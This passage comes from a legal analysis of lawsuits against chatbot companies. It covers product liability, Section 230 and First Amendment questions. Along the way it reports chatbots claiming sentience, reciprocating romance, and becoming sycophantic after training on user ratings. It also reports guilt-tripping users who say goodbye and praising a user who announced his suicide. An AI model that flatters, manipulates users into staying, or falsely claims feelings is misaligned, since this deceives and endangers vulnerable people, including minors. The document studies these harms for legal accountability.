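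Another of their results is more useful to a plaintiff. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. The chatbots also misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Even if the user starts the romance, a company can train its chatbot to decline or to say plainly that it is a machine, and a plaintiff can argue that the company failed to take that precaution.

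Data from the 19 people cannot show how often this happens to ordinary users. The researchers had no comparison group and note that many of the behaviors they counted also occur in harmless conversations.

### Did 93.5% of users stumble into AI relationships?

Futrelle also writes that only 6.5% of users in the Reddit forum had deliberately sought an AI relationship, and that the other 93.5% "essentially stumbled into them." That misreads the study. Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT collected 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts and used an AI model to classify them. This is what the posts said about how the relationship began:

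| How the relationship began | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Unintentionally | 10.2% |
| Intentionally | 6.5% |
| Not stated | 83.3% |

Futrelle appears to have subtracted 6.5 from 100 and counted every post that did not mention how the companionship began as an accidental start. Among the posts that did mention it, about 61% described an unintentional start and 39% an intentional one. The mistake is easy to make because the study says that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" and gives the two small percentages without mentioning the remaining posts in the same sentence.

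These figures are also shares of posts, not of people, so one member could account for several posts, and the most popular posts may not be typical. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026), another study of eight companion forums, found that only 45% of 5,504 posts concerned the user's own relationship with a chatbot.

Members may have a reason to say they fell in love by accident, for example while working on a poem, because it sounds better than signing up for an AI girlfriend. The MIT researchers noticed that people introducing themselves often stressed that they had never looked for an AI partner, and defended themselves against the stereotype that they were lonely or desperate.

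Still, some people become attached to a product they started using for another purpose. In 6.6% of posts, the relationship had begun with productivity tasks. About 37% of posts mentioned ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. These figures make it hard for OpenAI to argue that only people who choose a companion app are at risk, though they don't show which product produces the most relationships, because Replika users have their own forum.

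### What the companies knew

Unlike the internal documents on engagement in K.G.M.'s trial, Futrelle's evidence about chatbot companies mostly concerns what they permitted and how fast they moved.

Futrelle's strongest example is a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," which Reuters obtained. He says it allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal and policy teams, engineering leaders and chief ethicist had approved it. The company removed the passage only after Reuters asked about it.

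Senior staff had considered romantic conversations and allowed them, so Meta could hardly tell a jury that they were an unforeseeable fault. The passage Futrelle quotes shows that Meta permitted these conversations, but not that it wanted them in order to keep children online or that it built its business on them. Meta is also not a defendant in the main chatbot suits, and its rules aren't evidence of what OpenAI or Character.AI knew.

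The first evidence about OpenAI is its hurried launch of GPT-4o, which is also part of the Raines' case. Futrelle says that safety testing lasted only a week, and an employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." This hurts OpenAI on the question of reasonable care, since a jury could easily conclude that a reasonable company would have waited. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI engineered attachment. Futrelle also points out that the company dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, but that is weak evidence of how it trained its chatbots.

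A later, more informative episode began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Before the release, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good.

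Both sides can use OpenAI's withdrawal of the update. OpenAI can say that a company that sold flattery would not have withdrawn it so quickly. A plaintiff can answer that OpenAI then knew, from its own mistake, that training on users' approval could make a chatbot dangerously agreeable. The date of each death matters. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it cannot have affected him, and OpenAI's explanation does not prove what it knew while he was alive. Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams died that August, after OpenAI had this warning.

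OpenAI got another warning at about the same time, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Members of the Reddit forum described the change as a bereavement. One said that losing access for a week had felt like having a heart "ripped from my chest." OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back. By then, it almost certainly knew that some of its customers loved the model.

Other posts suggest that OpenAI was trying to discourage romance. One member complained that ChatGPT had become much stricter and "pretty much won't go any further than a kiss." Another had wept because OpenAI said it did not want its chatbots to feign love. These are users' impressions, but they count against the idea that the company depends on simulated affection. Bringing GPT-4o back fits that idea better, although a company might do the same for any popular product.

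### OpenAI's promise about time

When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promised that ads would not influence answers. The first claim is believable in the case of subscribers, because their extra messages cost the company money.

OpenAI's promise covers only the time users spend, so the company could keep it and still train for approval or return visits. The Chai experiment showed that retention can rise while conversations barely lengthen. Advisor Perspectives predicted that the promise would be the hardest of OpenAI's advertising commitments to keep. OpenAI has already changed its position on advertising, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called a "last resort."

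A chatbot may also behave in ways its company did not intend. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often deny optimizing for time spent, yet all 19 people in their study had received the kinds of messages associated with longer conversations. If OpenAI's internal records contradict its promise, the promise could become evidence against the company. If the records support it, OpenAI will have a good defense against a claim for punitive damages, but not a complete defense against a negligence claim.

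### Companion apps and general assistants

Futrelle's description of the business is broadly fair, because customers of a companion app are paying for the relationship. But that does not make the business unlawful. Adults can choose to pay for simulated affection, as they pay for romance novels. A plaintiff would have to show that the company provided it carelessly, for instance to children, or used it against people who were trying to leave. Flourish supports the second argument because it shows that a company can run a companion app without guilt-tripping users who say goodbye. The other apps guilt-trip users at such different rates that each company needs to be judged on its own conduct.

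OpenAI has much less need for users to become attached. It also sells to businesses and developers, and many people pay for ChatGPT to help with work. It is unclear how many people use general assistants for company. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involve emotional support, advice or companionship. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use.

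If only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users became dependent on it, that would be more than 1.2 million people. OpenAI could have a duty to look for this dependence even if it earned almost nothing from it. The better argument against OpenAI is therefore that it was careless because it trained a chatbot on people's approval, learned that this could go wrong, and did too little to protect or warn the users most likely to be hurt. That argument is closer to the two claims K.G.M. won than a theory that OpenAI set out to make people fall in love.

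## Is a chatbot a product in law?

Courts disagree on whether a chatbot is a product, and the answer affects what a plaintiff has to prove. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, applies to products but not services. If a court treats ChatGPT as a service, a family suing OpenAI has to prove negligence, as K.G.M. did.

Strict liability is a response to mass production. An injured customer often had no contract with the manufacturer and could rarely find out what had gone wrong in the factory. In 1944, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for such injuries because they could best prevent or insure against them. The court adopted that view in 1963. SCOCAblog argues that the same reasoning now covers social media and will be hard to ignore when plaintiffs apply it to chatbots.

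The usual starting point is the 1998 *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, which defines products as tangible goods sold commercially, plus other things distributed and used in a similar enough way. Services don't count. A chatbot is intangible, but it could still qualify, because California courts treat electricity as a product once it has passed the customer's meter.

### California's two tests for a defective design

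Under the consumer expectations test, jurors ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. For example, consumers expect that a blender won't explode when they chop food with it. In *Harcourt v. Tesla* (2026), which SCOCAblog quotes, a California appeal court asked whether the design fell below consumers' "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions."

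Under the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh the benefits of the design against its dangers. They consider whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose an alternative, but a cheap and obvious one makes that much harder to prove. The social media plaintiffs in Los Angeles listed 22 alternatives, including age verification, limits on session length, and a feed with a beginning and an end.

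A plaintiff can use both tests in the same case. Neither depends on what the company knew or intended.

### Judge Kuhl said no for social media

Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product claims on October 13, 2023, more than two years before K.G.M.'s trial. She thought these plaintiffs didn't have the problem that strict liability was meant to solve. They dealt directly with the social media companies rather than through a chain of shops and wholesalers. They also alleged that the companies had built the addictive features deliberately, not that the features had a flaw nobody had foreseen. Kuhl thought a court should judge that conduct under the law of negligence.

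She also thought neither defect test would work. Using product law here, she wrote, would be "like trying to fit a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole." A grandmother may use a social network to see pictures of her grandchildren, a business to find customers, and a child to watch puppies. Jurors would struggle to say what an ordinary consumer expects from something with so many uses, or which benefits to weigh against the risks. The platforms also adapted to each user, so people did not all receive the same thing.

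The judge said that platforms were intangible, but she went on to ask whether they resembled tangible products in ways that mattered. SCOCAblog leaves out most of her reasoning when it says she held that platforms are services because nobody can touch them.

Kuhl dismissed all four claims that relied on product law, including two that alleged negligence, but let a general negligence claim continue. A company that provides a service can still be negligent, so Dupré gives the wrong impression in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* when she writes that services can't face product liability claims, "including claims of negligence." Kuhl left open whether a plaintiff could bring a failure-to-warn claim outside product law, and K.G.M. later won on such a claim.

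The K.G.M. verdict therefore does not help with strict liability, which the Raines and the seven plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 plead before negligence. If they cite K.G.M. to support their strict liability claims, OpenAI can cite Judge Kuhl's 2023 ruling in response.

The official name of the plaintiffs' coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, doesn't help them show that ChatGPT is a product, because the Superior Court of California used it only as a title. Judge Kuhl had already refused to treat social media platforms as products just because the companies called them products in business.

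Her objection about varied uses applies well to ChatGPT, which people use for homework, coding and company, but less well to companion apps. Someone who downloads an app that advertises a virtual girlfriend knows fairly well what it is for, and jurors could probably agree on some basic expectations about its safety.

Judges applying California law have disagreed about whether other apps are products. In 2024, another judge of the Los Angeles court considered claims that minors had died after buying fentanyl from people they met on Snapchat. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" for Snapchat and refused to dismiss the product claims at that stage. A federal judge had dismissed product claims over the same app in 2023. Two California courts decided that the Uber app mainly provides a transportation service, but a federal court found that the app was a product.

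### The federal court considered each feature separately

The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) took a different approach on November 14, a month after Kuhl's ruling. The companies wanted Judge Gonzalez Rogers to classify their platforms as services, and the plaintiffs wanted them classified as products. She called both positions "overly simplistic and misguided" and examined the platforms' features one at a time.

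She rejected the plaintiffs' broader arguments. They said the apps were tangible because they made phones vibrate, and she answered that the phone itself vibrated. They compared downloading an app to buying a container from the Container Store, and she replied that a social media platform is not like a container. She also rejected the argument that hiring "product managers" made an app a product.

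But she accepted a narrower comparison. Parental controls on an app do a similar job to child-resistant caps on medicine bottles and parental locks on televisions, whatever the app shows. She classified age verification, parental controls and notifications to parents as products. It would be more natural to call the app the product and a missing age check its defect, but her method lets a plaintiff challenge one feature without persuading the court that everything on the platform is a product.

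Judge Kuhl drew the limits of product law from a 1991 case about a mushroom guide. Two mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after using the book to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that a physical book can be a product but the ideas and information in it are not. That holding is a serious obstacle to a product claim over a chatbot's wrong medical advice. Some courts have made an exception for navigation charts, which pilots rely on much as they rely on an instrument. Kuhl noted that every pilot who used a faulty chart would face the same defect. Chatbots differ in this respect because they may give different users different answers.

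Gonzalez Rogers applied the laws of New York and Georgia, which the plaintiffs had chosen for this purpose, so she did not decide the question under California law.

### Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the same question for a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She separated Megan Garcia's complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. On design, Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms.

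Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app," and not from "ideas or expressions within the app." The ruling let Garcia's product claims continue but did not make everything a chatbot writes a product.

The missing age check is easy to classify as design, but the characters' mannerisms are harder to classify. According to the complaint, characters stuttered to seem nervous and wrote "Uhm" and "Heh." A company may program that behavior, but the user encounters it as words. Conway did not say how a jury should separate design from words. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. AEI, the think tank where Calvert works, disagrees, arguing that the case was about whether a chatbot's words caused harm. Conway left open the separate question of whether those words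 are protected speech.

The ruling is useful to plaintiffs, but it is a weak basis for predicting what other courts will do. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, she was applying Florida law, and the case settled before any appeal court could review the decision. The closest decision she relied on came from a Florida trial court, which held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by a person hit by a distracted driver. Gonzalez Rogers had relied on the same decision, but mistook the court for an appellate one. Conway also quoted a recommendation from a case about Grindr, but the parties ended that case before any judge had adopted it.

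Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the federal court's approach from social media to AI, but one early ruling can't confirm a trend. Conway distinguished design from content, but she did not examine each feature separately, and she cited the social media decision as one side of a split among courts.

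Garcia's lawsuit could have continued even if the app did not count as a product. Conway also allowed her negligence claim, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

### The argument continued in 2026

Chatbot companies still dispute that a chatbot is a product in law. In May 2026, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October, OpenAI responded to three suits over the Florida State University shooting by telling a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one" (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

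Google's argument works well against a claim about one harmful reply but less well against a claim that an app never checked anyone's age, because that defect is the same in every conversation.

Plaintiffs can answer that a company builds one system and distributes it to millions of people. SCOCAblog makes this argument about social media feeds. It argues that people who point to personalization confuse the output with the product, and that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. The comparison is weaker for chatbots with persistent memory, because a sad conversation, for example, can affect how they respond to the same user later.

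SCOCAblog's better argument is that a service depends on human judgment. A doctor or lawyer provides a service by deciding what a particular client needs. A company that replaces that person with an automated system has built something more like a product. The argument applies even more clearly to companion chatbots than to social media, because a companion chatbot takes the place of a friend or partner.

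The essay is less convincing in saying that social media companies have no direct relationship with their users. ChatGPT's users have accounts with OpenAI, many pay it every month, and the company keeps running and changing the chatbot. When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, it changed the model for everyone within days. A blender manufacturer can't do that to blenders it has already sold. A plaintiff can partly answer the objection that the chatbot keeps changing by identifying the version that was running when the harm occurred. Legislators could also settle the question by statute, and some bills would declare AI systems to be products.

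For now, the feature-by-feature approach seems the most workable for chatbots, because a judge can treat an age check differently from a romantic message. But it leaves the hardest cases unresolved, since many of the features plaintiffs blame consist of things the chatbot says.

### One feature under three tests

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to a companion app every night for a year. Whenever she says goodbye, the chatbot pleads with her to stay, and she often keeps typing until three in the morning. She becomes depressed and fails at school. She sues the company in California for strict liability and negligence.

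If the judge followed Kuhl, the strict liability claim would probably fail before trial. If the judge followed Conway, the girl would need to challenge how the app handles goodbyes in general. An instruction to delay departing users, or a training reward for replies that kept them typing, would look like design. A single plea from a jealous character written by another user would look more like expression.

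If the claim survives, the plaintiff would have to show under the consumer expectations test that ordinary users don't expect a companion to keep a child awake by making her feel guilty about leaving. The company's advertising would matter, because an app sold as a supportive friend creates different expectations from one sold as a drama with possessive characters. The company might argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations about such new software, and that jurors should use only the risk-benefit test.

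Under that test, she would first have to show that the pleading contributed to her injuries. The company would then have to prove that the pleading's benefits outweighed its risks. It could argue that adults enjoy realistic characters and would find a companion dull if it never objected to a goodbye. She could propose that the chatbot simply say goodnight, at least to minors. The wellness app Flourish shows that this is feasible. The change would cost little to build, though the company might lose some late-night use. Jurors would have to decide how much that loss should count.

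A negligence claim would not require the judge to find that the app is a product. The plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently. She would want records of what the company tested, what users complained about, and whether anyone had suggested having the chatbot say a plain goodbye.

| Route | Main question about the pleading | Does the company's knowledge matter? |
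|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Was the app less safe than ordinary users expect? | No |
| Risk-benefit | Do the benefits of the pleading outweigh its risks? | No |
| Negligence | Would a careful company have prevented it? | Yes, including what it should have known |

Under all three, she would have to prove that the chatbot's pleading was a substantial factor in her harm. Even under strict liability, the company could argue that other things in her life caused it.

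The choice between a defect claim and a negligence claim matters most if nobody at the company intended the chatbot to plead with users to stay. If the pleading emerged from training on users' ratings, and the company learned of it only from complaints in March, a user hurt in January could still win under either defect test. To prove negligence, that user would have to show that a careful company would have tested how the chatbot responds to goodbyes before releasing the app.

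If managers had asked for the chatbot's pleading because it kept teenagers online, their emails would be strong evidence of negligence and could also support punitive damages. The girl would then have much less need for strict liability. K.G.M., whose lawyers had internal documents, was in a similar position. A family that can show only that a chatbot behaved badly, not that anyone chose or noticed the behavior, has more to lose if a court decides that the chatbot is not a product.

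## Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a chatbot's own words, because it protects a company from liability for what other people write, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. No court has yet tested that reasoning in a suit over a companion chatbot. If courts accept it, the people suing OpenAI and Character.AI can avoid the Section 230 problem that shaped K.G.M.'s whole case.

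### What a company has to show

Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act (1996) forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

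Courts usually follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), which turned this into a three-part test. The defense works only if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker; and
3. someone else provided the information at issue.

Instagram, YouTube and ChatGPT probably all count as interactive computer services. In the social media cases, the two sides argue mainly about whether a design claim treats the company as a publisher. A chatbot company may have more trouble than a social media company showing that someone else provided the words at issue.

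### The speed filter case

K.G.M.'s lawyers used an approach that the Ninth Circuit had allowed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road at very high speed and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour.

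The Ninth Circuit let the case continue. The parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have made the filter safer without changing or removing anything its users posted. The filter was also Snap's own work, so Snap could not say that someone else had provided it.

Some of the features K.G.M. blamed fit this model better than others. A beauty filter, like the speed filter, can do harm before the user posts anything, but endless scroll has no effect until there are posts to scroll through. In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, the lack of default limits on session length, and algorithms that promote addictive use. Judge Kuhl later let a jury consider endless scroll, so the two judges overseeing the social media litigation disagree about one of the main features in K.G.M.'s case.

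They may also disagree about warnings. K.G.M. won on a failure-to-warn claim. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the August ruling on when companies can appeal, notes that Gonzalez Rogers had expressed "skepticism" about the similar claims before her and let them continue only "for now."

The same ruling restates the test for whether a claim treats a company as a publisher. Judges look at the duty the company allegedly broke, and if that duty would require it to monitor third-party content, Section 230 bars the claim. Meta could have added a stopping point to Instagram's feed without reading any posts, which favors K.G.M. But a feed that stops also withholds the next post, and deciding whether to show a post is a large part of what publishers do.

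### What Meta and Google say

Both companies argue that K.G.M. relabeled a complaint about content as a complaint about design. A Meta spokesperson told MediaPost that her theory tries to "improperly circumvent" Section 230. The argument has some force. In a 2023 Los Angeles Superior Court ruling, Kuhl acknowledged that the plaintiffs' joint complaint sometimes blamed the apps' design for eating disorders and sometimes seemed to blame the posts.

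Some courts look at the substance of a claim rather than its label. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a case in which the judge barred every claim, "whether styled as negligence, failure to warn, design defect" or something else. That case is of limited help to Meta because one man had created all the material at issue, while K.G.M. did not trace her injuries to any particular person's posts.

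Other courts have sided with plaintiffs. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports a ruling that let the state pursue its claims over Instagram's design. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). It held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression.

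### Why chatbots are different

Section 230 probably doesn't prevent the Raines from suing over ChatGPT's words, because OpenAI's system composed them, including the "Still your friend" message it allegedly sent Adam Raine. This puts the Raines in a stronger position on this issue than K.G.M., who could not have sued Meta over a similar message written by another Instagram user.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) that OpenAI "is the publisher of ChatGPT output." Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it would not protect a chatbot's maker, according to Reason. His opinion does not settle the question, because courts interpret the words Congress passed and Cox was only one of the people who voted for them.

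The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion that included First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh, explains why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Volokh's view may carry more weight because he does not favor these lawsuits. He objects to juries deciding which works are too emotionally manipulative.

### The best case for immunity

A chatbot company could argue that its system is a neutral tool that turns other people's words into a reply. It could point out that the user writes the prompt, the model learned from text by millions of people, and on some apps another user invented the character. Each point has some force, but the phrase "in whole or in part" in Section 230 weakens all three because it means more than one party can be responsible for the same information.

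Under that phrase, a company can make some small contributions to content without becoming liable. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. A site keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's post, but not if it deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the painting." Roommates.com lost protection for part of its service because it required users to state characteristics such as sex through a drop-down menu, which helped them discriminate.

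The closest ruling on user prompts is about advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money to fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta's generative AI had written some of the false text at the scammers' request. Meta invoked Section 230, but in March the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The AI would not have produced the words without the scammers' "inspiration," he wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

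The same reasoning should apply when a lonely person asks a chatbot for comfort. The person's prompt affects the answer, but the person doesn't write the answer. A company would have a better argument for Section 230 protection if the person had dictated the answer almost word for word.

*Bouck* is still a modest precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the judge assumed the allegations were true and made no findings of fact. In June he dismissed the case. The investors had answered Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false ads, but that made their suit a securities fraud claim, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law. Chatbot plaintiffs face a similar danger, because arguing firmly that a company authored the words makes it easier for the company to call them its own speech.

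Judge Richard Seeborg, who wrote *Bouck*, is also hearing the Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI and would rule on any Section 230 defense OpenAI raises there.

The one phrase in Section 230 that helps the companies covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," which sounds a little like what a language model does. But this definition helps decide which businesses can use Section 230, not who provided a particular sentence. In a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting, though his remark was not a ruling.

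A chatbot's reply also differs greatly from its training text. A person who learned to write by reading novels is still the author of her own letters. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports a related ruling against LiveRamp, a data company accused of compiling and selling dossiers on people. The court held LiveRamp responsible "in whole or in part" for the dossiers. A chatbot's reply usually differs more from its sources than a dossier does. A chatbot company has a stronger Section 230 defense if the chatbot only retrieves a web page and quotes it exactly.

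**Characters written by users** are the hardest of the three for plaintiffs, and they matter most to Character.AI. Users there can create a character for others to talk to by writing its greeting and a description of how it should behave. The company describes its app as a place to "write your own stories" and "roleplay with original Characters," according to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*.

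Suppose a user writes a character description for a possessive boyfriend who hates goodbyes, and the chatbot playing him begs a 14-year-old girl to stay. Character.AI could say that the cruelty came from the person who wrote the character. Her family could answer that the company's model wrote the plea, and that the company had trained the model to follow such descriptions even with children. Under Section 230's words "in part," both the character's author and Character.AI could be responsible. The company's best reply is that it did not contribute *materially* to the harmful part. That reply would be stronger if the records showed that the description spelled out the begging, and weaker if it only told the model to be "romantic," which would leave most of the choices to the model.

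On the same day he ruled in *Bouck*, Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs there complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent ads, not that Meta had helped write them. By that reasoning, Character.AI may be protected when it recommends a character someone else wrote, but not when its model writes that character's lines.

| What allegedly caused the harm | Who provided it | Would Section 230 bar the claim? |
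|---|---|---|
| A user-written greeting, shown unchanged | Another user | Probably |
| The app's recommendation of a user-written character | Another user wrote the character; the company promoted it | Probably under *Suddeth*, probably not under *Anderson* |
| A reply the model composed in that character | The company, at least in part | Probably not |
| An ordinary ChatGPT reply | OpenAI | Very unlikely |
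| The lack of an age check | Nobody, since it is not a message | Unlikely |

### Who has raised the defense?

Chatbot companies have made surprisingly little use of Section 230. Character.AI did not cite it in its motion to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit (Tech Edition, *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*). The company did warn in the motion that the suit could restrict users' ability to "generate and participate in conversations with characters," which hints at the argument about user-written material. One observer told Fortune (2025) that leaving the defense out was "kind of a recognition" that it was probably not valid. That is plausible, but Character.AI was also arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and it may not have wanted to attribute the same words to someone else.

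OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses when it answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. Defendants often list every defense they might later want, so the listing is weak evidence of how much OpenAI expects from it. No judge has ruled on the Section 230 defense in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Law360's summary of OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Florida State University shooting suit does not mention Section 230.

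Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robert Starbuck, an activist, alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to others, or actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. It lost the motion in July. A strong immunity defense would have been a simpler way to end the case, so Google's choice suggests that its lawyers doubted they had one.

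In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still called the status of generative AI output an issue of first impression, meaning that courts had not decided it. A chatbot company could therefore try to claim Section 230's protection, and a suit against Elon Musk's xAI could lead to a ruling. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI's chatbot, Grok, turned photographs of them into sexual images, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. Because someone else supplied the photographs, xAI has a stronger argument than OpenAI has in a suit over a conversation. But the photographs weren't sexual until Grok altered them, and that alteration is what counts under *Roommates.com*.

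Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle the matter in 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the law, but Congress never passed it. Courts rarely infer much from a failed bill, and legislators sometimes propose to spell out what they think the law already says. The bill is therefore weak support for a company arguing that Section 230 must already cover AI. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin later introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government.

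### If K.G.M. loses on Section 230

The effect on chatbot suits would depend on the appeals court's reasoning. If the court accepts Meta's view that scrolling and notifications are ways of publishing users' posts, OpenAI would gain little, since no other user posted the messages Adam Raine received. Character.AI would benefit more, because it could argue that recommending a user-written character is like recommending a video.

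A ruling about beauty filters could hurt chatbot plaintiffs more. Of the features K.G.M. blamed, filters work most like generative AI, since the user supplies a photograph and the company's software changes it. In 2023, Kuhl described filters as a tool that the plaintiffs used to produce pictures. If the appeals court held that a filtered photograph is still entirely the user's content, OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's reply to a prompt is too. The comparison would be imperfect, because a filter leaves most of the photograph intact, while a chatbot writes every word of its answer.

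A victory for K.G.M. on Section 230 would also help chatbot plaintiffs less than it would help people suing Instagram, because it would confirm a way around an immunity that most chatbot plaintiffs probably don't face. They would still have to deal with the First Amendment. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a report for Congress, says the First Amendment probably protects online companies less broadly than Section 230 does.

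## Can a chatbot's design be judged apart from its speech?

A chatbot's design can be judged only partly apart from its speech. A court can separate a missing age check from anything a chatbot says, but it can't separate endearments or constant agreement from speech, because both consist of words. This is the hardest part of comparing the chatbot suits with K.G.M.'s. In that case, the judge could tell jurors to set content aside because scrolling and autoplay work the same way whatever is on the screen. Setting content aside in many chatbot suits would remove most of the alleged harm.

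Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* gives an example from the Shamblin family's complaint. On the morning Zane Shamblin died, he told ChatGPT that he was about to end his life, and it allegedly answered with praise and a farewell. Any explanation of what was wrong with that reply has to discuss its words.

The First Amendment applies to private lawsuits because a court that orders someone to pay damages is using the government's power. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case, reasoning that fear of a large award can deter speech more than fear of prosecution.

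### Character.AI's argument

In January 2025, Character.AI asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's whole suit on First Amendment grounds. Its lawyers compared her claims with failed suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and Dungeons & Dragons, and wrote that "the medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News.

The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the company argued that this right covers speech "regardless of its source," so the court would not need to identify a human speaker. Garcia also wanted an order changing how the chatbots worked, which AEI points out would have affected other users.

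In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman explains that a company might choose this approach to defend the words without admitting that it published them, which could hurt it in a defamation case. But he thinks Character.AI gave up some of its best arguments by saying so little about its own right to speak. He considers chatbot output plainly speech, but he was "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a listener's rights when the listener had allegedly become addicted and harmed himself.

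### What Judge Conway decided

In her May 2025 order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' rights. Businesses can sometimes do this for their customers. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who could not legally buy its beer.

But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway thought it had not explained how the two were alike. The Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

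Conway found Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* more helpful. Barrett asked whether any human being would have made an expressive choice if a social media company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts those were. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage."

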